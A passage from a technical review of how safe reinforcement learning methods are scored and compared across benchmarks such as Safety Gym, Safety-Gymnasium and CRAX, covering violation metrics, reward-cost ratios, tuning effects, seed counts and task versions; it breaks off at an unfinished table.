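| PPO-Lag | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

No method has a violation of exactly zero. The formula never goes negative, so a run just under the limit can't offset one just over it. A method that aims for the limit will therefore almost always average slightly above zero. Ray and colleagues allowed for this by asking for an average violation "within noise of zero", without specifying how much noise. They treated both Lagrangian methods as passing.

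Neither of those two methods dominates the other, because TRPO-Lag has the higher return and PPO-Lag has the lower cost rate. The 2019 benchmark therefore has no overall winner under its own rules. TRPO-Lag does win on the six environments that Ray and colleagues recommended to groups with less computing power, with a return of 0.565 against PPO-Lag's 0.38 and a cost rate of 0.322 against 0.323. But that win depends on the 0.001 difference in cost rate, which is too small to establish with three seeds.

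The rules also favor agents that do nothing. On the six environments with the four-legged Doggo, PPO-Lag's average return was 0.0. TRPO-Lag's was 0.054, but its cost rate was higher, so it doesn't dominate PPO-Lag. Both rank above CPO, which earned 0.552 but exceeded the cost limit.

### Putting a price on violations

A simple way to force a complete ranking is to subtract a multiple of the violation from the return:

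$$S_w=\bar J_r-w\,\bar M_c .$$

The weight w is the share of PPO's return that one would give up to remove all of PPO's excess cost. The table applies three weights to the 2019 averages.

| Method | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | **0.53** | 0.30 | −0.04 |
| PPO | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| CPO | 0.49 | **0.37** | 0.19 |
| TRPO-Lag | 0.32 | 0.32 | **0.31** |
| PPO-Lag | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

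TRPO leads for any w below about 0.58, CPO leads from there to about 0.79, and TRPO-Lag leads above that. TRPO ranks first at w = 0.5 and last at w = 1. Choosing w means guessing how much task success makes up for a given amount of harm, and Ray and colleagues wanted to spare designers that guess when training agents.

### Measuring against a reckless agent

Dividing by PPO's results makes the meaning of a score depend on how PPO behaved. In Safety-Gymnasium's results for Humanoid Velocity, TRPO-Lag had a cost of about 60 per episode against a limit of 25, while PPO's cost was about 960. Safety Gym's formula gives TRPO-Lag a violation of 0.04, close to the 0.026 that was treated as roughly zero in 2019. On Doggo Push, where PPO's cost was only about 33, the same cost of 60 would give a violation of 4.5.

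The formula doesn't work when PPO stays under the limit, as it did on CRAX's Humanoid Height. The denominator is then ε, so a method one unit over the limit would have a violation of one million.

Normalised returns have a similar problem. Ji and colleagues also divided rewards by PPO's, and on Point Push the early Lagrangian method RCPO scored 5.30. The best policy under a cost limit can't earn more than the best policy without one, so a score that far above 1 mostly shows that PPO learned the task badly. The next table averages these normalised rewards over the 20 navigation tasks and doesn't yet include cost.

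| Method | Mean of 20 tasks | Mean without Point Push | Median of 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCPO | **0.78** | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| CPO | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| TRPO-Lag | 0.64 | **0.63** | **0.66** |

Removing Point Push, one of the 20 tasks, reverses the order of all three methods. The median gives this reversed order even with Point Push included, because it limits the influence of any single task.

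### Safe on average

Averaging over tasks can make an unsafe method look safe. On Safety-Gymnasium's six speed-limit tasks, TRPO-Lag's low costs on other tasks offset its violation on Humanoid. Averaging this way makes no sense if the tasks represent different robots in different places.

The remedy is to ignore everything below the limit before averaging. For n tasks with costs $C_i$, the average excess is

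$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\Bigl(0,\;\frac{C_i}{d}-1\Bigr).$$

TRPO-Lag's average excess is 0.23, or nearly 6 units of cost per episode above the limit. Five of the eight constrained methods score 0 because they kept costs within the limit on every speed-limit task. Safety Gym's violation formula already ignored costs below the limit, but Ji and colleagues reported costs simply as multiples of the limit.

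The same problem affects the navigation tasks. PPO-Lag's cost averaged 0.84 of the limit over the 20 tasks, but it exceeded the limit on six of them, with a cost of 64 per episode on Ant Circle.

Percentage reductions in cost are no better, because a method can remove most of the cost and remain far from safe when the unconstrained agent breaks the speed limit at almost every step. Ji and colleagues report that PPO-Lag reduced cost by 98% on the speed-limit tasks compared with PPO, while losing 45% of the reward. TRPO-Lag reduced cost by 94% on Humanoid, but its cost was still more than twice the allowed limit.

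### Reward divided by cost

Ji and colleagues also reported the ratio of average normalised reward over ten tasks to average cost, measured as a multiple of the limit. They used this ratio to compare their code with older implementations of the same methods. Readers could easily take it as a ranking of the methods too, because a higher ratio appears to mean more reward for less harm.

The reward-to-cost ratio keeps rising as cost falls below the limit. An agent with a reward of 0.6 and a cost equal to the limit has a ratio of 0.6, while an agent with a reward of 0.2 and a cost of a tenth of the limit has a ratio of 2. The second agent ranks higher, even though both are safe in the constrained problem and the first is three times as good. In their own note on the figures, Ji and colleagues treat lower costs as better only above the limit, but the ratio also favors lower costs below it.

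The last column below recalculates the ratio with every cost under the limit counted as equal to the limit.

| Method | Mean reward | Mean cost ÷ limit | Printed ratio | Ratio without credit below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 0.44 | 0.69 | **0.64** | 0.40 |
| CPO | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| FOCOPS | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| TRPO-Lag | 0.52 | 1.02 | 0.51 | **0.44** |

PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag swap first and last place when the scores are recalculated. PPO-Lag had the lowest reward of the four methods but had come first because it used so little of its allowance. The new scores are close together, and TRPO-Lag's first place doesn't make it a good choice, because it exceeded the limit on five of the ten tasks. The ratio still lets extra reward on one task offset a violation on another.

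Ratios of reward to cost are also misleading when reward is negative. TRPO-Lag's reward on Car Button was −0.04, so causing more harm would have improved its ratio by bringing it closer to zero. A score that counts every episode with a violation as zero has the same weakness. If a safe episode had a return of −1.5, a collision would raise its score to zero.

### Counting wins and counting safe results

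Tomilin and colleagues summarise the CRAX results in two columns. One counts each method's wins over the 24 combinations of task and level, and the other gives the percentage of combinations on which its cost was below 25. The two columns rank the methods differently. PPO-Lag kept its cost below 25 on 96% of combinations but won only 2, while P3O did so on 71% and won 8.

The table adds two scores calculated from CRAX's detailed results. The first counts wins with the cost limit raised from 25 to 26. The second divides each method's reward by the best safe reward on the same combination, counts it as zero if the method's cost was 25 or more, and averages over all 24 combinations. PPOCost subtracts a fixed multiple of cost from reward.

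| Method | Wins | Safe | Wins with a limit of 26 | Share of best safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% | 8 | 0.58 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% | 5 | 0.40 |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% | 5 | 0.30 |
| PPO-Lag | 2 | 96% | 1 | 0.55 |
| PPO, reward only | 2 | 12% | 2 | 0.12 |
| PPO-PID | 1 | 79% | 1 | 0.48 |
| PPOCost | 1 | 50% | 1 | 0.39 |
| Sauté | 1 | 25% | 1 | 0.18 |

Both of CRAX's columns depend on a sharp cutoff at a cost of 25. P3O's seven unsafe results have costs between 25.2 and 29.0, while reward-only PPO's range from 36.7 to 1,244.7, yet they all count equally in the safety percentage. With a limit of 30, P3O would be safe in every case. On Point Goal at level 1, FOCOPS earned a reward of 37.2 at a cost of 25.1 and lost to PPO-Lag, which earned 34.3 at a cost of 24.9. At the top level of Reacher Reach, CRPO earned 140.0 but exceeded the limit by so little that its cost rounds to 25.0,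 and it lost to FOCOPS, which earned 125.4. Raising the limit by one unit would change three of the 24 winners and raise CRPO's safe share from 58% to 79%.

A sharp cutoff can put the method with the lowest reward first. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), a paper on learning costs from human judgements, includes a test with a cost limit of 20 on every task. On HalfCheetah, PPO-Lag earned a reward of 2,803 with a cost of 20.78, and the paper's own method earned 2,565 with a cost of 20.25. Only RLSF stayed under 20, so it would rank first under a sharp cutoff, even though its reward of 2,316 was the lowest of the four methods tested.

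Counting wins also ignores their margins. P3O beat Sauté on Walker Pathway at level 1 by 9,137 to 9,095, and FOCOPS beat PPO-Lag on Point Push at level 2 by 40.5 to 10.9, but each counts as one win. FOCOPS ranks second on wins because it is excellent at pushing and reaching, even though it earned less than a tenth of the best safe reward on Humanoid Velocity at every level. PPO-Lag was rarely the best but also rarely terrible, so it comes close to P3O on the share of the best safe reward.

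P3O's narrow lead on that measure depends on the top level of Spider Lift, which no safe method learned. P3O won there with a reward of 0.1, while the other safe methods scored 0.0 and reward-only PPO scored 15.6. Without that result, PPO-Lag leads by 0.57 to 0.56. A benchmark could avoid such wins by requiring a minimum reward. In the preference paper, a limit of 20 similarly pushed returns on Push and Button close to zero for every method, so those tasks no longer distinguished between the methods.

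### Keeping reward and cost apart

One alternative is to keep reward and cost as separate numbers. A method is Pareto-efficient if no other method has both a higher reward and a lower cost, and the efficient methods together form the Pareto front. Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *SafeOR-Gym* for planning problems such as running power stations and scheduling maintenance, because they wanted to avoid a single number that hides trade-offs.

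They did still want to name a best method in each environment. To do so, they rescaled reward and cost to run from 0 to 1, giving $\tilde R$ and $\tilde C$, and computed

$$S_\alpha=\alpha\tilde R-(1-\alpha)\tilde C$$

for 101 values of α from 0 to 1. The efficient method that scored highest over the largest part of that range was the best performer. This is fairer than choosing one weight, but it assumes that every α is equally plausible, including values that give safety almost no weight.

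In their maintenance problem, an industrial plant has to meet demand with three compressors that need regular repairs. Reward is the negative of production and purchasing expenses, so a plant that fails to meet demand can still earn a high reward. SAC-Lag and its PID variant tied for the highest reward, −274, but each had a cost of 11,461 against a limit of 25. TRPO-Lag, the only method within the limit, had a reward of −1,273 and a cost of 19.85.

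The rescaling explains most of this result. If the lowest and highest values among the eight methods set the scale, the two SAC methods lead for every α above about 0.60, which is 40% of α's range. TRPO-Lag leads for α below 0.36, and FOCOPS leads in between with a cost of 616. Rescaling turns a cost 458 times the limit into a number just under 1, which a high enough reward can outweigh. Ramanujam and colleagues warn that rescaling can shrink large differences in violations and so favour methods with high rewards. They also count how often each method stayed within the limit, which exposes cases like this one.

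Pareto analysis also gives credit for reducing safety cost further below the limit. In scheduling five power generators over a day, TRPO-Lag had a safety cost of 9.19 and FOCOPS had 0, both well under the limit of 25. TRPO-Lag's operating expenses were about 1% lower, so it wins under the constrained rule. FOCOPS was the best performer under SafeOR-Gym's Pareto analysis, which counts the difference between 9.19 and 0.

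SafeOR-Gym has a better yardstick for reward than PPO's score, because training a better baseline wouldn't change it. Conventional optimisation software can solve the benchmark's deterministic problems exactly, so Ramanujam and colleagues know the highest reward possible without violating any constraint. On the generator problem, FOCOPS's expenses were about 12% above the optimum.

### Publishing the whole trade-off

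A single point per method shows its performance at only one setting, so researchers have to train it repeatedly at different cost limits or penalty weights to see its whole trade-off between reward and cost. In HASARD, Tomilin and colleagues trained PPOCost with weights from 0.1 to 2 in all six games and obtained a wide range of combinations of reward and cost. They single out two of the suite's 18 combinations of game and level in which PPOCost had the highest reward of any method within the cost limit, but they note that finding a good weight takes slow, resource-intensive trial and error. A ranking that includes only the successful weight doesn't account for that effort.

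Researchers who compare whole fronts still often reduce each one to a single number. They usually use hypervolume, the size of the region of outcomes that a front beats, measured from a reference point. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on multi-objective reinforcement learning, uses hypervolume because it doesn't require knowing the true best front, but notes that its values are hard to interpret and have no direct link to usefulness.

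The reference point also affects the ranking. With a reference return of 0, the hypervolume of a single method in the 2019 results is its return multiplied by the gap between the reference violation and its own violation. With a reference violation of 1, TRPO-Lag scores 0.325 and CPO scores 0.319, but raising the reference violation to 1.2 puts CPO ahead, 0.476 to 0.391.

Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements have a saturation point, beyond which further safety adds nothing. If they are right, the trade-off between reward and cost below the limit is irrelevant, and a score should not reward very low costs. This argument is sound when the limit comes from an application, such as a battery's capacity. It then makes sense to rank methods by reward, including only those that stay within the limit on each task, with a stated allowance for noise.

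The argument is much weaker for a limit of 25 that isn't based on a real hazard. A hospital that can tolerate a cost of 5 learns little from a ranking at 25, since the order may be different at 5. It needs each method's reward on each task at several limits. Single scores can still help readers navigate a large set of results, but they can't replace those results.

The main obstacle to training at several limits has been computing time, since five limits take five times as long as one. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that their full CRAX evaluation takes two weeks on one graphics processor, and that an equivalent run on the older Safety-Gymnasium suite would take close to a year. Five limits would therefore take about ten weeks on CRAX and nearly five years on Safety-Gymnasium.

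## How much of a result comes from the code, the tuning and the seeds?

Two papers disagree about how well Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) satisfies safety constraints. In 2017, Achiam and colleagues found that it did so better than a Lagrangian method. In 2019, Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, found that CPO violated the constraint in almost every Safety Gym environment, while Lagrangian methods more or less satisfied it. They called this surprising and noted that it contradicted the 2017 paper. Neither paper contains an obvious mistake, but their experiments differed in tasks, code and settings, any of which could have changed the ranking.

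### Possible explanations for CPO's reversal

Ray and colleagues blamed approximation error for CPO's failure to stay within the cost limit. If CPO's prediction of the next policy's cost is too low, that policy goes over the limit. But TRPO-Lag, a Lagrangian method, also relies on approximate updates, and it stayed within the limit.

One likely reason is that the Lagrangian method carries its penalty weight from one update to the next. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and every new policy's cost is 15 higher than predicted. CPO computes a new penalty at each update from predictions that are again 15 too low, so its cost stays at 40. The Lagrangian weight keeps rising until the measured cost falls to 25, whatever caused the excess. Ray and colleagues did not test this explanation.

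They also inferred that Safety Gym was harder than the tasks CPO had previously been tested on. Their results for the three robots support this. CPO's average violation of the limit, as a fraction of reward-only PPO's, was 0.35 with Point, 0.36 with Car and 1.07 with the four-legged Doggo. The Lagrangian methods stayed at or below 0.054 with all three. Zhao and colleagues later saw a similar pattern in GUARD, where methods based on CPO learned safe behaviour with simple robots but had trouble once tasks passed a certain complexity.

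The robot can't be the whole difficulty, though, because in 2017 CPO approximately kept to its limit with a simulated humanoid, which is much harder to control than Point. The scattered obstacles, which Safety Gym rearranges for every episode, are a more likely cause. The humanoid's task, Circle, had no obstacles, and its only safety requirement was to stay in the safe zone.

Ray and colleagues also left out the failure predictor, a learned estimate of coming danger that most of the 2017 experiments added to CPO's cost. This addition gave CPO a safety margin and an earlier warning than an indicator cost provides.

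Achiam and colleagues had measured the predictor's effect by comparing CPO's true costs with and without it. The predictor almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors, but CPO nearly met the limit without it as well. Judging by those tasks, leaving it out would explain a small overshoot but not the large one of 2019. The predictor might matter more among Safety Gym's obstacles, which could be tested directly by running CPO there with it switched on. The 2017 Lagrangian baseline had also been trained on the padded cost, so the predictor was not an advantage unique to CPO.

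Tuning may have contributed too. The 2017 Lagrangian baseline used a constant step size and started from a weight of zero, while Ray and colleagues tuned each class of algorithm by hand. They cautioned that their results did not show the best that any class could do.

### One method, several code libraries

Researchers in ordinary deep reinforcement learning already knew that code, tuning and seeds affect results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2018) found that different code for the same algorithm could give very different results. It also showed that two groups of five runs, identical except for their seeds, could look like two different algorithms. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) urged researchers to report intervals instead of single averages over a few runs.

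Ji and colleagues produced comparable evidence for safe reinforcement learning, although they meant it as a check on their own work. They released SafePO, a library of algorithms, together with Safety-Gymnasium. They compared four SafePO algorithms with older implementations on four navigation tasks and six speed-limit tasks, always with a cost limit of 25. The older code came from OpenAI's 2019 benchmark, Gronauer's RL-Safety-Algorithms and the original FOCOPS implementation. The table shows some of the largest gaps, with reward as a share of reward-only PPO's and cost as a multiple of the limit.

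| Method and task | SafePO: reward, cost | Older code: reward, cost | Source of older code |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag, Point Goal | 0.47, 1.50 | 0.66, 0.77 | OpenAI |
| TRPO-Lag, Humanoid Velocity | 0.72, 2.38 | 0.05, 0.01 | OpenAI |
| CPO, Walker Velocity | 0.39, 0.81 | 0.44, 1.85 | OpenAI |
| FOCOPS, Car Goal | 0.52, 0.93 | 0.79, 2.45 | FOCOPS's inventors |
| FOCOPS, Car Button | 0.04, 1.21 | 0.53, 6.02 | FOCOPS's inventors |

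PPO-Lag fails the safety test on Point Goal in SafePO but passes it in OpenAI's code, where it also earns more reward. FOCOPS fails on Car Button in both versions, but it takes about 30 unsafe steps per episode in one and 150 in the other.

SafePO and OpenAI's code share three methods, which gives 30 comparisons over the ten tasks. In 12 of them, one version is within the cost limit and the other is over it. Some of these reversals mean little, because constrained methods tend to finish close to the limit. But in eight of the 12, both costs are more than 10% away from it.

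Differences in tuning probably explain part of this. SafePO used two hidden layers of 64 units for most robots and 20,000 steps per batch, while the 2019 benchmark used layers of 256 units and at least 30,000 steps. Ji and colleagues list detailed settings for SafePO only, so a reader can't separate the effect of the code from that of the settings.

On Humanoid Velocity, CPO, TRPO-Lag and PPO-Lag all earned between 5% and 7% of PPO's reward in OpenAI's code, compared with 71% or 72% in SafePO. A setting or piece of code that all three share, such as the learning rate or the scaling of inputs, is a more likely cause than an error in how one method handles cost, which would not affect all three so similarly. TRPO-Lag's cost of 0.01 in OpenAI's code is no achievement, since the robot had barely learned to move.

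The original FOCOPS code kept within the cost limit on all six speed-limit tasks and exceeded it on all four navigation tasks, as expected if its settings suited speed limits. On Car Button, it earned 13 times the reward of SafePO's version and incurred five times the cost. The two versions seem to trade off reward and cost differently, and a weaker penalty in the original code would be enough to produce the gap.

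The task version could also matter for navigation. Ji and colleagues changed the physical parameters of Point and Car to stop them shaking, so a run in the original Safety Gym would use slightly different robots. But steadier driving alone seems unlikely to change FOCOPS's cost fivefold.

The comparison also helps answer the question about CPO. The next table shows the average cost over the four navigation tasks, again as a multiple of the limit.

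| Code library | CPO | TRPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2019 code | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| RL-Safety-Algorithms | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| SafePO | 1.5 | 1.1 |

CPO had the higher cost on all four tasks in every library, so a bug in OpenAI's code can't explain the 2019 result. But the size of the gap depends heavily on the code. On SafePO's full set of 20 navigation tasks, CPO and TRPO-Lag each exceeded the cost limit on 12, though CPO exceeded it by more on average.

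In SafePO, CPO stayed within the cost limit on all six speed-limit tasks, which have no obstacles, while TRPO-Lag exceeded it on two. This fits the idea that CPO works well on simple tasks like those of 2017 and does worse on tasks with obstacles. Point Circle is an exception. It is derived from one of the 2017 tasks, on which CPO had followed the limit almost exactly, but in SafePO, CPO's cost was 1.74 times the limit.

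Separate implementations of the same algorithm can give similar results when researchers match the conditions. Tomilin and colleagues compared their CRAX implementation of PPO-Lag with the one in OmniSafe, another library for safe reinforcement learning, on Ant Velocity. They used the same speed limit, cost limit, episode length and number of training steps, and ran each version with ten seeds. Both versions ended with a reward near 3,000 and a cost that hovered around 25.

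The CRAX and OmniSafe learning curves still differed. CRAX's version levelled off after about a million steps and OmniSafe's after 1.9 million, so a comparison that stopped at one million would have favoured CRAX. CRAX also started at a score of about −10, and OmniSafe at about −175. OmniSafe can output actions larger than the robot's motors allow, and the task penalises their full size before the simulator cuts them down. CRAX squeezes every action into the permitted range first.

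### Which settings matter?

The warnings in the documentation for Lagrangian methods are mainly about the penalty weight. According to OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* page, a large starting weight or step size can leave the agent with little reward, and small values can let it break the constraint. Ji and colleagues give similar advice and add that a large step size makes the weight swing too much.

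Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, traced the trade-off between return and cost on eight tasks as the weight varied. They found that results were highly sensitive to the weight, and that how restrictive a task is depends on the cost limit.

The mathematics of the trade-off suggests why. Let V(d) again be the highest return possible under a limit of d. An agent trained with a fixed weight λ maximises return minus λ times cost, so when V is smooth it settles at the cost where

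$$V'(d)=\lambda .$$

Suppose the return from one more unit of allowed cost falls steadily from 1.05 at a cost of 10 to 0.95 at a cost of 60. If the weight on cost, λ, is 1.1, the best policy has a cost of 10 or less, but if λ is 0.9, it has a cost of 60 or more. Hitting a limit of 25 takes a λ of 1.02, which few designers would guess in advance. Automatic adjustment can bring λ close to that value, but small changes in λ around it still cause large swings in cost.

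Giving each state its own weight doesn't remove the problem. When a neural network supplies the weights, correcting the weight for one state during training also changes the weights for similar states. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this as a cause of larger oscillations.

The tuning experiments in CRAX give a different picture of what matters for the final policy. Tomilin and colleagues varied one setting at a time on Point Goal, Point Push and Reacher Reach, with three seeds. When they increased the step size of PPO-Lag's weight tenfold, the final cost stayed between 24.5 and 25.2 on the first two tasks and ranged from 22.3 to 28.3 on Reacher Reach. These results are consistent with the warnings, because runs of 500 million steps give the weight a long time to settle, and the final score doesn't show how much it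 fluctuated during training.

Reward depended far more on general settings unrelated to safety, especially the clip setting ε in PPO. When PPO updates a policy, it divides the new probability of each recorded action by the old one. Once this ratio leaves the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε in the direction that training favours, further change no longer improves PPO's objective. With ε = 0.3, an action can become about 30% more likely before this happens, and with ε = 0.1, about 10%. The table gives rewards on Point Push after 300 million steps.

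| Method | ε = 0.3 (default) | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 25.3 | 74.7 | 81.2 |
| PPO-PID | 31.4 | 75.3 | 81.4 |
| P3O | 34.0 | 66.7 | 82.1 |
| FOCOPS (has no clip setting) | 50.3 | – | – |

FOCOPS leads comfortably at the default setting but comes last by a wide margin at ε = 0.1. The costs barely change, although P3O's rises to 25.9 and PPO-PID's is 25.1, so only PPO-Lag would count as safe under CRAX's strict cutoff.

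CRAX's main rankings use the default ε of 0.3, which comes from Brax, an earlier simulation suite whose settings suited robots that run without constraints. FOCOPS won Point Push at all three difficulty levels, half of its six wins. At level 1, it earned a reward of 64.3 after 500 million steps, less than PPO-Lag earned in 300 million with ε = 0.1. Tomilin and colleagues did not repeat the ε sweep at the two higher levels, so FOCOPS's wins there may be secure.

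Tuning also improved FOCOPS. Weakening the term that keeps its new policy close to the old one raised its reward on Point Push from 52.8 to 71.2, still short of 81.

FOCOPS's strength on Reacher Reach depends partly on the default settings. With those settings, FOCOPS earned a reward of 112.9 and PPO-Lag earned 38.0. When Tomilin and colleagues quadrupled the bonus that PPO-Lag receives for keeping its actions varied, its reward rose to 117.3. Much of FOCOPS's lead in pushing and reaching tasks comes from general learning settings that suited it better than its rivals, but a reader of the main rankings could conclude that it handles constraints better.

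Some methods stay weak however researchers tune them. Sauté tracks the remaining cost allowance and uses a discount to set how quickly that allowance loses importance. On Point Goal, the default discount of 0.99 gave a cost of 93.6. Raising the discount to 0.999 cut the cost to 0.2, but the reward fell to −0.6. None of the settings in CRAX's sweep combined a low cost with a good reward on this task.

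How much a new method appears to gain therefore depends partly on the effort spent tuning its baselines. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report up to 74% fewer violations than existing Lagrangian methods. They attribute the existing methods' failings partly to sensitivity to settings. If they are right, better settings for those methods might recover some of the gain. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla and colleagues put considerable effort into tuning PID Lagrangian, a variant with a more responsive penalty weight, and found no significant difference from TRPO-Lag.

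### How many seeds are enough?

Ray and colleagues used three seeds per environment in 2019, and many later papers did the same. To test how reliable averages over so few seeds are, Tomilin and colleagues trained eight methods with 20 seeds each on all eight level 1 tasks in CRAX and measured how the 95% confidence interval around the mean narrows as seeds are added. Averaged over tasks, methods, reward and cost, the interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five.

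The usual formula for the half-width of such an interval is

$$h=t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where n is the number of seeds, s is the standard deviation between runs, and $t_{n-1}$ is a multiplier that allows for having estimated s from so few runs. The multiplier is 4.3 for three seeds, 2.8 for five and 2.3 for ten. If s is 17% of the mean, the half-widths are 42%, 21% and 12%, and the first two are close to CRAX's figures. Going from three seeds to five halves the interval, mostly because the multiplier shrinks. Halving it again takes about 13 seeds.

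If the interval around a reward of 100 has a half-width of 40%, the true value could be anywhere from 60 to 140. A competing method that scores 130 might be better, equal or worse. Yet rankings in this field often depend on gaps of that size or smaller.

The right number of seeds depends on the task. With ten seeds, the interval was about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle but about 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. A suite that prescribes the same number for every task will use more runs than necessary on the easy tasks and too few on the hard ones.

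Three seeds can also give false confidence. On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to produce similar results and later ones did not. A reader who sees only the three-seed interval can't tell that this has happened.

These are two of the three tasks in CRAX's tuning sweeps. The sweeps used three seeds, but the effect of the clip setting is still convincing. Rewards rose for three methods each time the setting was lowered, from 0.3 to 0.2 and then to 0.1, which would rarely happen by chance.

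Smaller effects in the sweeps deserve less trust. On Reacher Reach, with default settings and 500 million steps, P3O's reward was 31.4 over three seeds in a sweep and 98.6 over ten seeds in the main results. PPO-Lag's reward was 56.8 in the sweep and 100.2 in the main results. All five methods that appear in both sets of results did better in the main results on this task, so Tomilin and colleagues may have measured reward differently in the two sets, and the gap may not be just luck. Whatever the cause, the gap is larger than most of the effects the sweep on that task was designed to detect.

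CRAX's average for three seeds, taken as 40% either side, gives a rough way to judge the gaps between code libraries, since Ji and colleagues also report their comparison "over 3 seeds". On Point Goal, PPO-Lag's cost would lie between 0.9 and 2.1 times the limit in SafePO and between 0.46 and 1.08 times in OpenAI's code. These ranges overlap, so luck could have contributed to that reversal. CRAX's own Point Goal results varied much less than its average, but they came after 50 times as many training steps as Safety Gym allows for Point, and from 128 evaluation episodes per policy. Luck is a poor explanation for the FOCOPS gap on Car Button, where the ranges would be 0.7 to 1.7 and 3.6 to 8.4 times the limit and don't overlap.

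Seed noise is a poor explanation for CPO's reversal. Three seeds in each of 18 environments make 54 runs per method, and averaging over them removes much of the noise. CPO's average violation was more than 20 times that of either Lagrangian method, and the same ordering appeared on navigation tasks in two other code libraries.

More seeds do not always produce a narrow interval. On CRAX's hardest tasks, the interval was still about 30% with 20 seeds because the agent occasionally failed to learn a useful policy. An average over successful and failed runs may not resemble any single run. Someone who can train ten agents and keep the best needs to know how many will fail, while someone who can train only one needs to know how bad a failure is. Publishing the reward and cost of every run would provide both pieces of information.

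## Can scores from different suites and versions be compared?

Two groups can use the same code, settings and seeds and still train agents on different tasks. Safety Gym, Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX all have a task called Point Goal, but a good score in one suite might be a poor score in another. Tasks also change within a suite when developers release a new version or researchers adapt a task to their method.

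### Why Safety Gym had to be rebuilt

Safety Gym controls the MuJoCo simulator through separate software called mujoco-py. Ji and colleagues note in the Safety-Gymnasium README that Safety Gym needs a version of mujoco-py from October 2019, and that mujoco-py was last updated on 19 November 2021. Because mujoco-py also requires particular compiler versions, Safety Gym became awkward to install on newer machines. Version 0.26 of Gym, the standard interface between agents and environments, then changed how the two exchange data.

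Safety-Gymnasium kept Safety Gym's three robots, three tasks and difficulty levels, but Ji and colleagues changed much of what lay underneath:

- The suite calls MuJoCo directly and installs version 2.3.0 of the simulator.
- Point and Car have new physical parameters, which stop them shaking.
- There are two more robots for navigation, the four-legged Ant and Racecar, which steers like a real car.
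- Circle became a full task, with walls marking the edge of the safe zone, and the speed-limit tasks are new.
- The environment reports cost as a separate output at each step, where Safety Gym put it among miscellaneous information.

Safety-Gymnasium also fixed some of Safety Gym's bugs. The new physics, robot parameters and bug fixes could all change scores on the old tasks. In code, Point Goal at level 1 is Safexp-PointGoal1-v0 in Safety Gym and SafetyPointGoal1-v0 in Safety-Gymnasium, but both papers shorten the name to PointGoal1 in their results.

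Running one program with the same settings in both suites would be the best way to measure the effect. Ji and colleagues compared code libraries instead, so the published scores allow only a rough check. For Point Goal at level 1, returns rise to about 25 in Ray and colleagues' 2019 learning curves, and reward-only PPO scored 26.3 in Safety-Gymnasium. Results on the Push tasks differ much more. With Point at level 1, returns reached about 10 in 2019, but in Safety-Gymnasium PPO scored 0.8 and the best constrained method scored 4.35. With Car, every method's cost stayed below 100 per episode in 2019, but PPO's final cost was 181 in Safety-Gymnasium.

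The new physics may have made pushing a box harder. But Safety-Gymnasium's tests also used a smaller neural network for PPO, and an agent that learned badly could produce the same gap.

### Later versions of Safety-Gymnasium

Safety-Gymnasium has changed since its release. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of safety-gymnasium*, version 1.1.0 revised the camera-based tasks set on a building site and introduced a motor-racing task. Version 1.2.0 added the FreightFranka robot and more multi-agent environments.

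When Ji and colleagues wrote the README, they had not uploaded either version to Python's standard package index because the files were too large. The usual install command therefore installed an older release, and only users who downloaded the files by hand got the new one. Two papers could both report results on the building-site tasks in "Safety-Gymnasium" even though the tasks differed. The release notes list no changes to the ordinary navigation tasks in these two versions.

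The developers handled the speed-limit tasks better, changing the ending of each task's name when they revised the limits. Safety-Gymnasium's documentation lists the current tasks with the ending v1. The same cost refers to different speeds on v0 and v1 of Humanoid Velocity, but a reader can tell which version a paper used if it gives the full task name.

### When researchers alter a task

Some researchers change what the agent observes. In *SafeDreamer*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) trained agents to predict their surroundings and use the predictions to choose safe actions. In tasks where the agent receives sensor readings instead of images, the researchers modified the readings to make the prediction model easier to learn.

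They cite three earlier papers as precedents for this change, all presenting methods that use a model of the environment: *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, by Liu and colleagues (2020), and 2022 papers by Sikchi and colleagues and by Jayant and Bhatnagar. The altered observation seems to have become standard in this line of work, although the citations don't establish that all four groups used exactly the same version. Scores for these methods may therefore benefit from easier observations, while published scores for CPO or TRPO-Lag would not.

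Huang and colleagues also gave their image-based agents both a front and a rear view, an arrangement they took from Safety-Gymnasium. Each action lasted four time steps, so an agent made 250 decisions in an episode of 1,000 steps. They lowered the cost limit from 25 to 2.

Huang and colleagues reran the competing methods and state that all their experiments used identical settings, which makes comparisons within the paper reasonably fair. But the competitors' scores now differ from those originally published. For Safe SLAC, an earlier image-based method, Huang and colleagues raised the number of steps per action from two to four, trained on longer sequences, and lowered the cost limit. Its score in their paper reflects those conditions and shouldn't be used in place of the original result.

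### Which tasks papers report

Ray and colleagues recommended six tasks for small budgets: Point Goal at levels 1 and 2, and Point Button, Point Push, Car Goal and Doggo Goal at level 1. These six tasks make constrained methods look better than the full suite does. The table shows average returns from the 2019 experiments as a share of PPO's.

| Tasks | CPO | TRPO-Lag | PPO-Lag |
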